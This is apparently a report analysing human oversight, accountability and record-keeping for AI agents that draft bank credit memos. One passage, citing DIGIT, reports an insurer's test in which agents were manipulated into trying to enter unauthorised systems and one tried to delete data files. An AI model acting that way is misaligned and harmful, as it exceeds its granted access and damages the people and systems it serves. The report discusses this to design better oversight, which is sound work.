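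Lending limits show why comparing agents with employees can be misleading. A bank raises an officer's limit after several good years because it expects the officer to judge larger loans equally well. An agent's supplier, however, may replace the underlying model without adequate notice, a risk the Board described in June. The good record would then belong to a system the bank no longer uses. GFMA similarly said that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose effective capabilities can change afterwards, and asked for more attention to monitoring them in use.

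### The argument that case-by-case approval cannot scale

Doubts about human-in-the-loop oversight were growing before the Board's draft. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that the approach was breaking down as AI spread through regulated firms (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", Computer Weekly reports.

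The argument assumes that a proper review takes a roughly fixed amount of time. If reading a small-business file takes 30 minutes, 1,000 files a week take 500 hours, the work of about 14 reviewers on 35-hour weeks. Ten times as many files would need about 143 reviewers. Better memos that link each figure to its source could shorten the review, but a person would still have to read the accounts.

It also assumes that agents will greatly increase the number of cases. This is plausible for card payments and compliance alerts, but in lending the number of borrowers limits the increase. ING's market share in Dutch consumer loans roughly tripled after it automated them, and few banks could expect a tenfold increase.

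The argument also assumes that banks won't hire reviewers in proportion to the number of files. If the bank keeps 14 reviewers and receives 10,000 files, each file gets just under three minutes. The bank could hire more reviewers, so the limit is financial. If a reviewer costs $80 an hour and a review takes half an hour, each review costs $40. That is 0.02% of the bakery's $200,000 loan but 4% of a $1,000 overdraft. The bank could easily afford to review the bakery's loan, but reviewing the overdraft might use up most of the profit on it.

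If reviewers have only three minutes, their approval is very likely worth very little as a check for errors that appear only in the accounts. Exactly how many more errors they miss with so little time is unknown, but a bank could measure this by planting errors in memos and giving officers different amounts of time to review them.

The final and weakest premise is that other forms of oversight would protect customers and the bank at least as well. Limits and monitoring can show that an agent mishandles equipment sales in general, but they don't protect an individual borrower whose file nobody opened.

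The argument is much stronger for an agent's individual actions. The Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. If each loan file involved 200 steps and a person spent one minute approving each step, 1,000 files a week would take 3,333 hours, or about 95 reviewers. Breeden's remark was about such actions, and her examples were agents that shop and trade, so it doesn't follow that a bank can't have a person decide on each loan.

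The June draft intends human-in-command for highly autonomous systems, and separately says that monitoring agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as the use of agents grows. The Asian Banker reads the draft as favouring human-in-command for agents because reviewing each decision doesn't scale. But an agent that drafts credit memos has little autonomy in this sense, and the draft also describes the bank whose analysts approve every new fraud rule.

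### When half an hour is worth it

Some decisions about people arguably justify a half-hour human review. Before it had an agent, the bank paid an analyst to work through the bakery's file. The regional bank that cut the time for preliminary proposals from more than a day to 15 minutes could add a 30-minute review and still keep most of the time saved.

The agent's low average error rate also doesn't help an applicant it wrongly refuses. The baker may lose the lease on the second shop, and another bank that uses a similar model may refuse the application for the same reason.

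A bank has less reason of its own to look for mistaken rejections than for mistaken approvals. A bad loan shows up in its accounts when the borrower stops paying, but its data won't show that a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank may unknowingly lose a few thousand dollars in interest, while the applicant bears most of the harm. Mistaken approvals can also hurt borrowers, especially those who have pledged a house, but the bank loses money on those loans and eventually notices.

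Concern for applicants justifies the cost of review only if the review works. In the earlier example, the officers' review left the bank with slightly more wrong decisions than it would have made without review. That concern is therefore a reason to review fewer files properly, starting with the refusals, rather than every file in a hurry.

### A scheme for 1,000 files a week

A bank can combine the two positions by sending a person every file that meets certain conditions and checking a random sample of the rest. The numbers below are hypothetical.

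| Why a person reads the file | Files a week |
|---|---|
| Total lending to the borrower would exceed $150,000 | 100 |
| The file is unlike those in the bank's tests | 60 |
| A document is missing, or figures conflict | 110 |
| The agent recommends refusal, or worse terms than the customer asked for | 230 |
| Less repeat counts of files that meet several conditions | −100 |
| Random sample of the other 600 files | 60 |
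| Second reading of files that an officer has already decided | 20 |
| Memos with planted errors | 10 |
| Total | 490 |

These reviews take 30 minutes each, or 245 hours in total, so the bank needs seven reviewers instead of 14. With ten times as many applications, the triggers would flag 4,000 files, but the bank could keep the same number of sampled files and planted memos. It would then need about 58 reviewers instead of 143.

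The amount should include the customer's existing loans, or a relationship manager could avoid a review by splitting one request into two. The novelty trigger covers borrowers in an unfamiliar industry and every file in the first weeks after a change to the model, harness or lending policy. The trigger for refusals has no minimum amount, because a $15,000 loan can matter as much to a market trader as $200,000 does to the bakery.

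Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should apply the triggers wherever possible. According to DIGIT, the final guidance includes a case in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files. A bank can't rely on a manipulated agent to request permission. An agent that is working normally may also fail to flag a case that needs review. The Board gives a low confidence score as an example of a reason to involve a person, but an agent that has overlooked the van sale would have no basis for lowering its score.

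The bakery's request would reach an officer because of its size. If the baker asked for $100,000 and had no other loans, the same error might not trigger a review, because the agent would find the file complete and recommend approval. The bank could add a program that searches the accounts for equipment sales and sends those files to an officer. But it can write such a program only for mistakes it already knows about, so it uses the random sample to find others.

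Someone also has to be responsible for the thresholds. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the Board's consultation, warned that when responsibility is split among model risk, cyber, data and other teams, each sees only a component. The risk function is a better choice than the lending team, which will want to raise the thresholds whenever a backlog builds up. The Board's draft similarly recommends that people who didn't design or develop a system should monitor it.

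The scheme leaves 540 files a week that nobody reads before the loan goes ahead. The agent decides those loans, and the bank has to delegate that authority to it openly. The board may not want to do this, and the June draft gives fully automated decisions in critical business areas as an example of what a board could prohibit. If the board refuses, the bank needs the 14 reviewers, because seven people signing all 1,000 files would have less than 15 minutes for each.

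### How many files to sample

If a share p of the agent's recommendations is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n files contains at least one error is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, the bank needs to review at least 299 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. At 60 files a week, the review takes five weeks.

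| Error rate | Files for a 95% chance of at least one error | Weeks at 60 files a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 |

If the bank checks 299 files and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which could still mean several bad recommendations a week. Sampling measures the agent's accuracy but protects very few individual borrowers. If six of the 600 files contained errors, a weekly sample of 60 would catch fewer than one of them on average.

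The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only 30%, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.3%, and the bank needs to sample 998 files instead of 299. The reviewer should therefore work from the original documents before seeing the memo, and take longer than usual. Giving each sampled file an hour would add 30 hours a week, less than one full-time reviewer's workload.

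A random sample can still miss rare kinds of mistake. If the agent mishandles equipment sales, which matter in one file in 500, a random sample of 299 files has only a 45% chance of including such a file. The bank can deal with this by sampling more heavily from unusual groups, such as businesses that have recently sold assets or changed owners.

The bank should also decide beforehand what it will do when it finds errors. Two errors in one week's sample of 60 files would be weak evidence of a problem, because a true error rate of 1% would produce at least that many by chance about one week in eight. Ten in five weeks would be a good reason to send all the files back to officers until someone finds the cause. But reading the other 540 files would take 270 hours a week, so a bank that has kept only seven reviewers would have to borrow staff or make customers wait.

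### Reading the override rate

The Board recommends looking at how people respond to an agent over time. Staff who always approve its recommendations unchanged may be rubber-stamping them, and certain patterns of overrides may indicate a pervasive problem with the agent.

A very low override rate is ambiguous because several quantities determine it. With e, c and s again standing for the agent's error rate and the officers' catch and spoil rates:

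override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

The override rate in a bank's logs doesn't show how many of the agent's errors officers miss. Suppose officers at two banks override 1% of recommendations, and every recommendation they override is wrong. At one bank the agent is wrong 1% of the time, so officers catch every error. At the other it is wrong 10% of the time, so officers catch a tenth of the errors and 90 bad recommendations in every 1,000 go through.

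The scheme's second readings estimate how often the agent was wrong on files that officers decided, and its planted memos estimate what share of the agent's errors officers catch. If the override rate is 3.4%, the agent is wrong 5% of the time and officers catch 30% of its errors, then good overrides make up 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of all files. The other 1.9% are bad overrides, so officers wrongly override 1.9 / 95 = 2% of the agent's correct recommendations. If the catch rate comes from only 100 planted memos, its margin of error means that this 2% could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, even if the bank knows the agent's error rate exactly.

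Activity logs can help detect rubber-stamping sooner. An officer who signs 40 memos in an hour spends an average of 90 seconds on each, and the system can record whether they opened the accounts. Once officers know about these signs, they can easily fake them, for example by leaving a document open without reading it. A target for overrides would be worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, so it is a better basis for deciding who needs training or fewer files.

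### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that banks use to assess individuals' creditworthiness. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and to stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

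Article 26 also requires the bank, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence and authority match two parts of the Board's test. "Support" could reasonably include time and access to the original documents, although the Act doesn't specify this. Neither article mentions incentives. On automation bias, the Act requires only that overseers be aware of it, and experiments with warnings suggest that awareness alone changes behaviour very little. Planted errors and second readings would give a bank much better evidence that its oversight works.

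Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every credit decision. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for credit. Having people review only a sample of decisions and those that meet set triggers could therefore satisfy Article 14, if the reviewers have what they need to intervene.

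The GDPR is the tighter constraint on the 540 files that nobody reads. Decisions on loans to individuals in this group are likely to count as solely automated, so the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If it relies on the customer's explicit consent or on contractual necessity, contestability is a legal duty rather than one option among six. The bank must then let the customer ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

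This scheme sends every refusal to an officer, but after the SCHUFA judgment the officer's signature alone may not take the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The half hour the officer spends on the applicant's documents is the bank's best evidence that a person made the decision.

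## Who answers for a decision the agent shaped

An officer who spends half an hour on an applicant's documents can fairly say they made the decision. If the decision is wrong, the people who chose the agent, tested it, and decided how many files the officer would get that day may also have contributed to the mistake.

Suppose a caterer who trades in their own name asks the bank for $60,000. The agent's memo gives the business's cash flow as $44,000 and its yearly loan payments as $40,000, a coverage ratio of 1.10. The bank's minimum is 1.25, so the agent recommends refusal and an officer signs. But the caterer spent $10,000 last year repairing a flooded kitchen, and the invoice was in the file. Without that one-off cost, the ratio is 54,000 / 40,000 = 1.35, and the caterer qualifies.

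The bank later finds three causes. The harness gave the drafting agent only a table of figures. The old model used to request the notes to the accounts anyway, but the supplier had replaced it a month earlier without telling the bank. The validation team had tested the agent on one-off income, such as the sale of a van, but never on one-off costs.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the plainest sense, whoever does a task is responsible for it. The agent did most of the work on this refusal by reading the figures and writing the memo, and the officer completed it by signing.

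Accountability is the duty of a named person or institution to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. The duty exists before anything goes wrong. An agent can't be accountable, because it has no salary, licence or career to lose.

Legal liability exists only where a court or regulator can order compensation or impose a penalty. Banks generally have no duty to lend, so a mistaken refusal may leave nobody liable unless it also breaks a law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids racial discrimination in both business and consumer lending.

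Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted badly. It depends on what they knew, or should have known, and on whether they had a real chance to act differently.

| Who | Task | Accountable for | Personal or company liability | Blameworthy if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Allowed agents in small-business lending | The limits on what the bank delegates | Very unlikely over one loan | It ignored reports of wrong refusals |
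| Accountable executive (chief credit officer) | Approved the way officers use the agent | All lending decisions made with it | Regulatory penalties in some countries | They knew officers had no time to read files |
| Business owner of the agent (head of small-business lending) | Chose the harness settings | How well the agent does its job | Unlikely, though the bank can discipline them | They knew the agent no longer saw the notes |
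| Officer | Signed the refusal | This decision | Unlikely, though the bank can discipline them | They had time to read the invoice and didn't |
| Validation team | Tested the agent | The quality of the tests | Unlikely, though the bank can discipline them | Any competent tester would have included one-off costs |
| Model supplier | Replaced the model | What it promised in the contract | To the bank, up to a contractual limit | It knew the change mattered and kept quiet |

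Any legal claim the caterer has will normally be against the bank. Accountability and blame can also fall on different people. A chief credit officer who started yesterday is accountable for this refusal but is not to blame for it. An engineer at the supplier who knew the new model skipped the notes might deserve blame, but has no duty to explain anything to the caterer.

### The responsibility gap

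The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour, even in principle, so it would be unjust to hold them morally responsible or liable. Since society won't give up such machines, it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

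The premise about control is plausible for blame but much less so for liability. Employers are often liable for harm that employees cause at work, even when the employer could neither predict nor prevent it. Institutions that use software are in a similar position, and a bank that wrongly refuses a loan cannot excuse itself by blaming its agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed.

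The premise about prediction is only partly true of a bank's agent. Nobody can say in advance what the agent will write about the caterer, but the bank can test it on a thousand closed files and estimate how often it will be wrong. The bank also decides which loans the agent handles and how much a person checks. Most agents don't keep learning in use as Matthias had in mind, since a model's weights stay fixed until somebody changes them. However, a supplier may change them without the bank's knowledge, and the bank then can't predict the effect.

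Some mistakes will remain that no competent person would have foreseen. Nobody deserves blame for these, but the same is true of some honest mistakes by human analysts, and banks have coped with those. So for banks, the argument doesn't establish a gap in liability towards the customer. But a human analyst can explain what they were thinking and take more care next time. When an agent makes the mistake, nobody will find out what happened and fix it unless the bank gives someone that job.

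### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described an opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when their speed readings were unreliable.

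The argument applies to a bank only if the officer had little control and would take the blame anyway. How much control the officer had varies from one file to another. The officer had enough to catch the $10,000 repair if given 30 minutes, the original documents and the authority to disagree, but not if given three minutes and a memo.

The second is plausible, because the officer's name is on the refusal but no signature shows who chose the harness settings. The bank would still have to compensate the caterer if the law required it, so any unfair blame would fall inside the firm, as a lost bonus or a disciplinary record. Elish's evidence comes from case studies, mostly of aviation and nuclear power, so it shows how this can happen but not how often. There don't yet seem to be any documented cases involving loan officers and language-model agents.

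A bank can test whether blaming the officer is fair by planting similar errors in other officers' memos and giving them the same time and the same screen. If they catch only 30%, most of them would also have refused the caterer, and disciplining one officer won't fix much. If they catch 95%, this officer probably needs training or has been careless. The bank should run this test before deciding on discipline, because almost any clue looks obvious once a mistake is known.

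The accountable executive can also take the blame for failures they had little control over. A bank may name one person as accountable for every agent it runs, to satisfy a regulator, without giving that person the power to turn any of them off.

### What the bank's liability leaves unsettled

The bank is liable to the customer whichever tool it used, but that doesn't settle who is responsible within the bank. A court that orders the bank to pay doesn't decide which department's budget the money comes from.

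Suppose the legal department pays $300,000 a year in compensation for the agent's mistakes. The head of small-business lending could prevent $200,000 of this by spending $100,000 on a better harness. The bank would gain $100,000, but the lending team would spend $100,000 from its own budget and receive none of the savings, so it has a reason to put off the improvement. Charging compensation to the team that owns the agent removes this conflict.

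Liability also does little for people who don't complain. If the caterer threatens to sue, the bank has to look at that one file, but it may not have assigned anyone to search for other applicants with one-off costs. Liability doesn't settle who can suspend the agent in the meantime either. The lawyers may be the first to know about the problem but have no access to the controls.

### Who has to answer, country by country

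Some countries partly settle who answers for these decisions by requiring banks to name the people responsible. Others set expectations for managing models and mostly let banks decide who is responsible.

| Country | Instrument | Date | Legal force | Does it cover language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Senior Managers and Certification Regime | In force for banks since March 2016 | Statute and binding rules | Yes, because it covers the business whatever the tool |
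| US | SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13 | 17 April 2026 | Non-binding guidance | No |
| US | OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | 4 November 2026 | A resource for examiners | Yes |
| Canada | Guideline E-23 | Published September 2025, effective 1 May 2027 | Supervisory guideline rather than law | Yes |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Proposed November 2025 | Guidelines rather than law | Yes |
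| China | Interim measures on banks' online lending | July 2020 | Binding regulation | Probably, if the agent works as a risk model for online loans |

The UK regime is the strictest in holding individuals responsible. Regulators approve the people who hold a bank's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can penalise the senior manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. One mistaken refusal would rarely be a breach, but hundreds caused by an untested model might be. The chief credit officer would then need evidence of the steps they took, and it wouldn't help to point out that an agent wrote the memos. The UK has been working on a simpler version of the regime since 2025.

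In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The issuing agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Good practice under the guidance includes naming the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

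Even without the footnote, the US guidance would fit a memo-writing agent poorly, because it defines a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates". A default probability from a scorecard is a model output under this definition, but the agent's written argument for refusing the borrower because of that probability is not. The argument may matter more than the number to an officer who relies on the memo. The UK's model-risk principles, in effect since May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital, also cover qualitative outputs.

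The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for public input on generative and agentic AI "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described the request as still planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

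Canada does the opposite on scope. Its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, included AI methods in the definition of a model in Guideline E-23, which also sets out separate roles for a model's owner, developer, reviewer and approver. If the caterer's bank were Canadian, it would have to decide who owned the agent before it could show that it met the guideline, and it would have until May 2027 to do so.

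The Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposed guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and agents, and would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Institutions would have a year to adapt once the guidelines are final. The Authority's guidelines aren't law, but how well an institution follows them can affect how the Authority assesses it. Separate guidelines from 2020 already ask financial institutions to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions.

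China encourages banks to innovate with AI while managing the risks. Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector*, calls this approach "develop first", in contrast to the EU's "regulation first". Lin recommends that regulators begin with non-binding principles, turn them into practical methods through pilots and handbooks, and only then write binding rules on AI risk. Those rules should be technology-neutral and build on banks' existing risk regimes.

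This sequence would let regulators learn before they commit, but in the meantime it lets each bank decide how to handle accountability for new uses. Lin's interviews are also limited evidence of how accountability works inside banks in China, because the regulators Lin interviewed were from Singapore and the staff of Chinese state-owned companies worked in those companies' Singapore operations. Lin therefore relied on speeches and published reports for much of the other evidence.

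China's 2020 measures on online lending are binding. They require banks to divide up responsibility for developing, reviewing, monitoring and retiring their risk models, and forbid them to outsource the management of those models.

### Does the US exclusion leave banks without a standard?

The case for the exclusion is that rules written for one generation of technology fit the next one badly. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing technologies may need a different approach. For example, if a full independent validation takes ten weeks and the supplier replaces the model every eight, the bank will never finish validating a model before it is out of date.

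*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old framework, SR 11-7, didn't fit but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. When several agents in one process work from each other's output, it is harder to say where one person's responsibility ends. The piece asks whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee or function, accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

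State attorneys general also want more from the federal government. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

A third view is that examiners can manage with the powers they have. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that they already have some suitable tools (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). The legal basis for this is strong because the Federal Reserve's guidance preserves supervisory action against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance also leaves banks to choose controls for the tools it excludes, as part of their general risk management, which is why the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concluded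 that generative and agentic AI are not exempt from supervisors' expectations.

Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, although they don't require particular practices. According to The Daily Record (2026), they ask who has the authority to intervene when a system goes wrong. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the published set of questions and risk tiers for their examiners.

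But supervisors may not use the powers they have. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. If an examiner finds that nobody owns the caterer's agent but has to show a material financial risk before objecting, the finding may lead to no action, because wrongly refused loans to small firms rarely threaten a bank's solvency.

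The charge that there is no replacement is weaker since November, when the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating AI, which it calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that boards and senior managers identify accountable executives and "use-case owners". It sets no expectations for banks, but a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. Banks treated the 2011 guidance as a standard for 15 years, although it too was formally only guidance.

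One example in the framework could mislead examiners. The OCC suggests that a simple agent with the power to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to "internal drafting assistance". That is often true, but the caterer's refusal came from a drafting assistant. The framework's criteria include the degree of human oversight, so an examiner who asks what officers do with the drafts could still reach the right answer.

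The argument that rules become outdated quickly is good for technical requirements, such as how to validate a particular kind of model, but much less convincing for accountability. A requirement to name one person who can suspend the agent would apply just as well after the supplier replaced the model. The agencies could adopt that requirement now and wait to set test methods until they know more.

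### What a contract can pass to a supplier

British regulators have already penalised an executive over a supplier's failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built and run by an affiliated company, and many customers lost access. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier properly. When the bank outsourced the work, he became responsible for checking whether the supplier was ready.

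The US agencies take a similar view of banks' legal obligations. In September 2026 they proposed guidance on suppliers and other third parties to replace the 2023 version. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is non-binding and gives more weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

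The proposal would focus most on relationships whose disruption could cause a significant breach of law or material financial harm. The caterer's supplier had no outage, but its service got worse at one thing. A bank that reads "disruption" as an interruption of service could leave such a supplier out of the higher-risk group.

A bank can pass tasks such as running tests or keeping logs to a supplier, but it can usually pass on only part of the cost of a mistake. American Banker's opinion piece says that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose the bank pays its supplier $300,000 a year, and the faulty update leads to 400 wrong refusals that cost $2,500 each to reopen and compensate, or $1 million in total. Even if the supplier admits fault, the bank recovers at most $300,000 under that cap and bears at least $700,000.

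The vendor that signed the contract may also have little control over the model. Many vendors build their agents on a model rented from a larger AI company, so they can't promise a bank more notice of changes than they get themselves. The Daily Record reports that US examiners ask whether subcontractors meet the bank's own standards and whether the bank can leave a vendor that suffers a safety breach.

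Insurance may not cover the rest. The opinion piece also notes that since January, insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The exclusion probably matters little for a wrongly refused loan, because such policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some advertising claims. A bank should check its professional liability policy instead.

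People affected by a decision sometimes bring claims against the supplier of the software behind it. In 2024 a US federal court let job applicants pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software had screened them, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Rejected borrowers might try a similar argument, but the case concerned employment law, and the ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. Even if such an argument succeeded against a supplier, it would not release the bank from liability.

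The most useful contract clauses for the caterer's bank would have given it 60 days' notice of a new model and the right to keep using the old one until testing was complete. The validation team would then have had a chance to find the fault, whereas a larger indemnity would only have reduced the bank's costs afterwards.

### One owner for each duty

A bank can assign each duty to someone who has the power to perform it. The table shows one possible allocation by job title for the hypothetical bank. The bank would add a person's name beside each title.

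| Duty | Owner | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Have the board decide which decisions the agent may shape or make | Chair of the board's risk committee | Call a vote each year and let the permission lapse without one |
| Answer for lending decisions made with the agent | Chief credit officer | Suspend the agent |
| Keep its instructions, tools and settings suitable | Head of small-business lending | Change them and pay for repairs |
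| Test it before use and after each change | Head of model validation | Block a release |
| Set the triggers that send a file to a person | Chief risk officer | Change them without the lending team's consent |
| Give officers enough time for each file | Head of credit operations | Hold files back or bring in staff |
| Judge the individual file | The officer who signs | Open every document and disagree without asking permission |
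| Find out about the supplier's changes in time | Head of supplier management | Refuse an update |
| Reopen wrong refusals | Head of complaints | Search closed files and order a new decision |
| Check that the other owners do their jobs | Head of internal audit | See all records and report to the board |

Committees can advise any of these people, but work assigned to a committee tends to wait until its next meeting. In a small bank one person may hold several duties, but the head of small-business lending should still not test the agent.

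With this allocation, the bank can also meet the Basel Committee's request for an audit trail of who gave input to a decision. For the agent's memo, the bank can record the head of small-business lending and the version of the model and harness. The officer's name then represents only the officer's own judgement.

In the caterer's case, the head of small-business lending has to restore the notes to the accounts, and the head of model validation has to add one-off costs to the tests. The head of complaints has to look for similar refusals made since the model changed. At 230 refusals and reduced offers a week, four weeks produce up to 920 files, so the head of complaints needs staff to check them.

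Responsibility for the supplier's missing notice is harder to assign. The head of supplier management had a duty to find out about changes, but couldn't fulfill it because the contract gave the bank no right to advance notice and no way to refuse an update. Blaming that person would create another crumple zone. Until the bank renegotiates the contract, the duty belongs to the chief credit officer, who can suspend the agent or run a fixed set of test files through it every morning to detect a change. If the chief credit officer can't do either without the supplier's cooperation, the board decides whether to stop using the agent.

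## Explaining and reconstructing a decision afterwards

Before the chief credit officer can answer for the bank's decision to refuse the caterer, somebody has to find out how it was made. By the time the caterer complains, the officer may have signed hundreds of other memos and the supplier may have changed the model again. How much the bank can establish by then depends mostly on what it kept from the original decision.

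### Four kinds of answer

If the caterer asks why the bank refused the loan, the bank may have a reason to put in its letter. It may have a faithful account, one that correctly identifies what produced the agent's recommendation. It may be able to repeat the result by running the agent on the file again. It may also be able to reconstruct the process by working out from records what the agent read, which tools it called and what it passed from one step to the next. A bank can have any one of these without the others.

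| The bank has only | How this could happen with the caterer's refusal |
|---|---|
| A reason for the customer | An employee picked "insufficient time in business" from a list for the letter, although the agent objected to the coverage ratio. The bank kept no logs and can no longer use that version of the model. |
| A faithful account | On the day of the refusal, an engineer changed the cash flow from $44,000 to $54,000, and the agent switched to approval. The bank knows which figure decided the outcome. But it kept no log of where the figure came from, the supplier has since withdrawn the model, and nobody has written to the caterer. |
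| A repeatable result | The bank runs the agent ten more times and gets ten refusals. It has no log of the original run, nobody has tested which facts matter, and the letter hasn't gone out. |
| A reconstruction | Logs show that the drafting agent received a table of figures without the notes. But the bank can't rerun the model to test which figure in the table mattered, and it hasn't given the caterer a reason. |

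The refusal was a mistake in every row. A bank that had all four would know much about how it reached the decision, but would still have to check whether the decision was right.

### The verifiability gap

Han gives the name "verifiability gap" to the shortfall between the evidence needed to justify a delegated decision and the evidence the bank has kept:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

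The more authority the bank delegated, the more verification it needs. How much it needs also depends on who is asking, what standard they apply and how much time has passed. The caterer may only want to know the main reason, while an examiner six months later may want every step. For each loan, the gap between the verification the bank needs and what it has is never below zero, so extra evidence about one loan can't make up for missing evidence about another.

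Han also expresses the gap in bits, the unit of information. Suppose an examiner knows only that the agent recommended refusal, and considers four processes equally likely: the old model or the new one, each with or without the notes to the accounts. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A record of the model version supplies one bit, which leaves a gap of 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Han points out that a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the bank can reconstruct anything, because the formula counts all stored information, relevant or not. For example, storing the results of two coin tosses would also supply two bits.

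A bank couldn't calculate this for a real loan file, and Han's experiments don't estimate it. The formula is more useful as a guide to what the bank can do about a gap. The bank can delegate less, keep better records of each step, or preserve the model so that it can be run again. The bank largely controls its record-keeping, but it often doesn't control whether the model is preserved, because the supplier owns it.

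### Repeating a decision after the model changes

Two of Han's four studies test whether an institution can recover an earlier decision after a model update. One used 32 invented cases in credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management. Han ran each case three times on each of four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days, using the same instructions. The second release's most common verdict matched the first's in every case. The third and fourth releases each matched it in 29 cases (90.6%). Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy", but the cases with changed verdicts differed between the third and fourth releases.

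The supplier had also removed a control that helps users get the same answer again. Temperature sets how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, and Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set it to zero, the least random setting. On a small model that Han ran locally, a single agent at temperature zero gave its usual verdict every time. Without control of the temperature or the random draws, a single agent did so 83.1% of the time and a chain of ten agents did so 74.4%.

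Using a dated model version at temperature zero did not guarantee the same verdict every time on a supplier's servers. Claude Haiku, run this way, departed from its usual verdict once in 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, run without those controls, did so once in 960, when it referred a credit application it normally approved, citing a single late payment. Han treats these as counterexamples, since one event is too few to estimate a rate.

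The other study of updates did not involve a language model. Han trained a simple statistical model on 5,808 home-equity credit records published by FICO, a credit-scoring company, and then trained a second version on 7,745 records. The code and the thresholds stayed the same. On 1,937 other applications, the two versions ranked borrowers almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on the standard measure, but they reached different decisions on 23 of the applications, or 1.2%.

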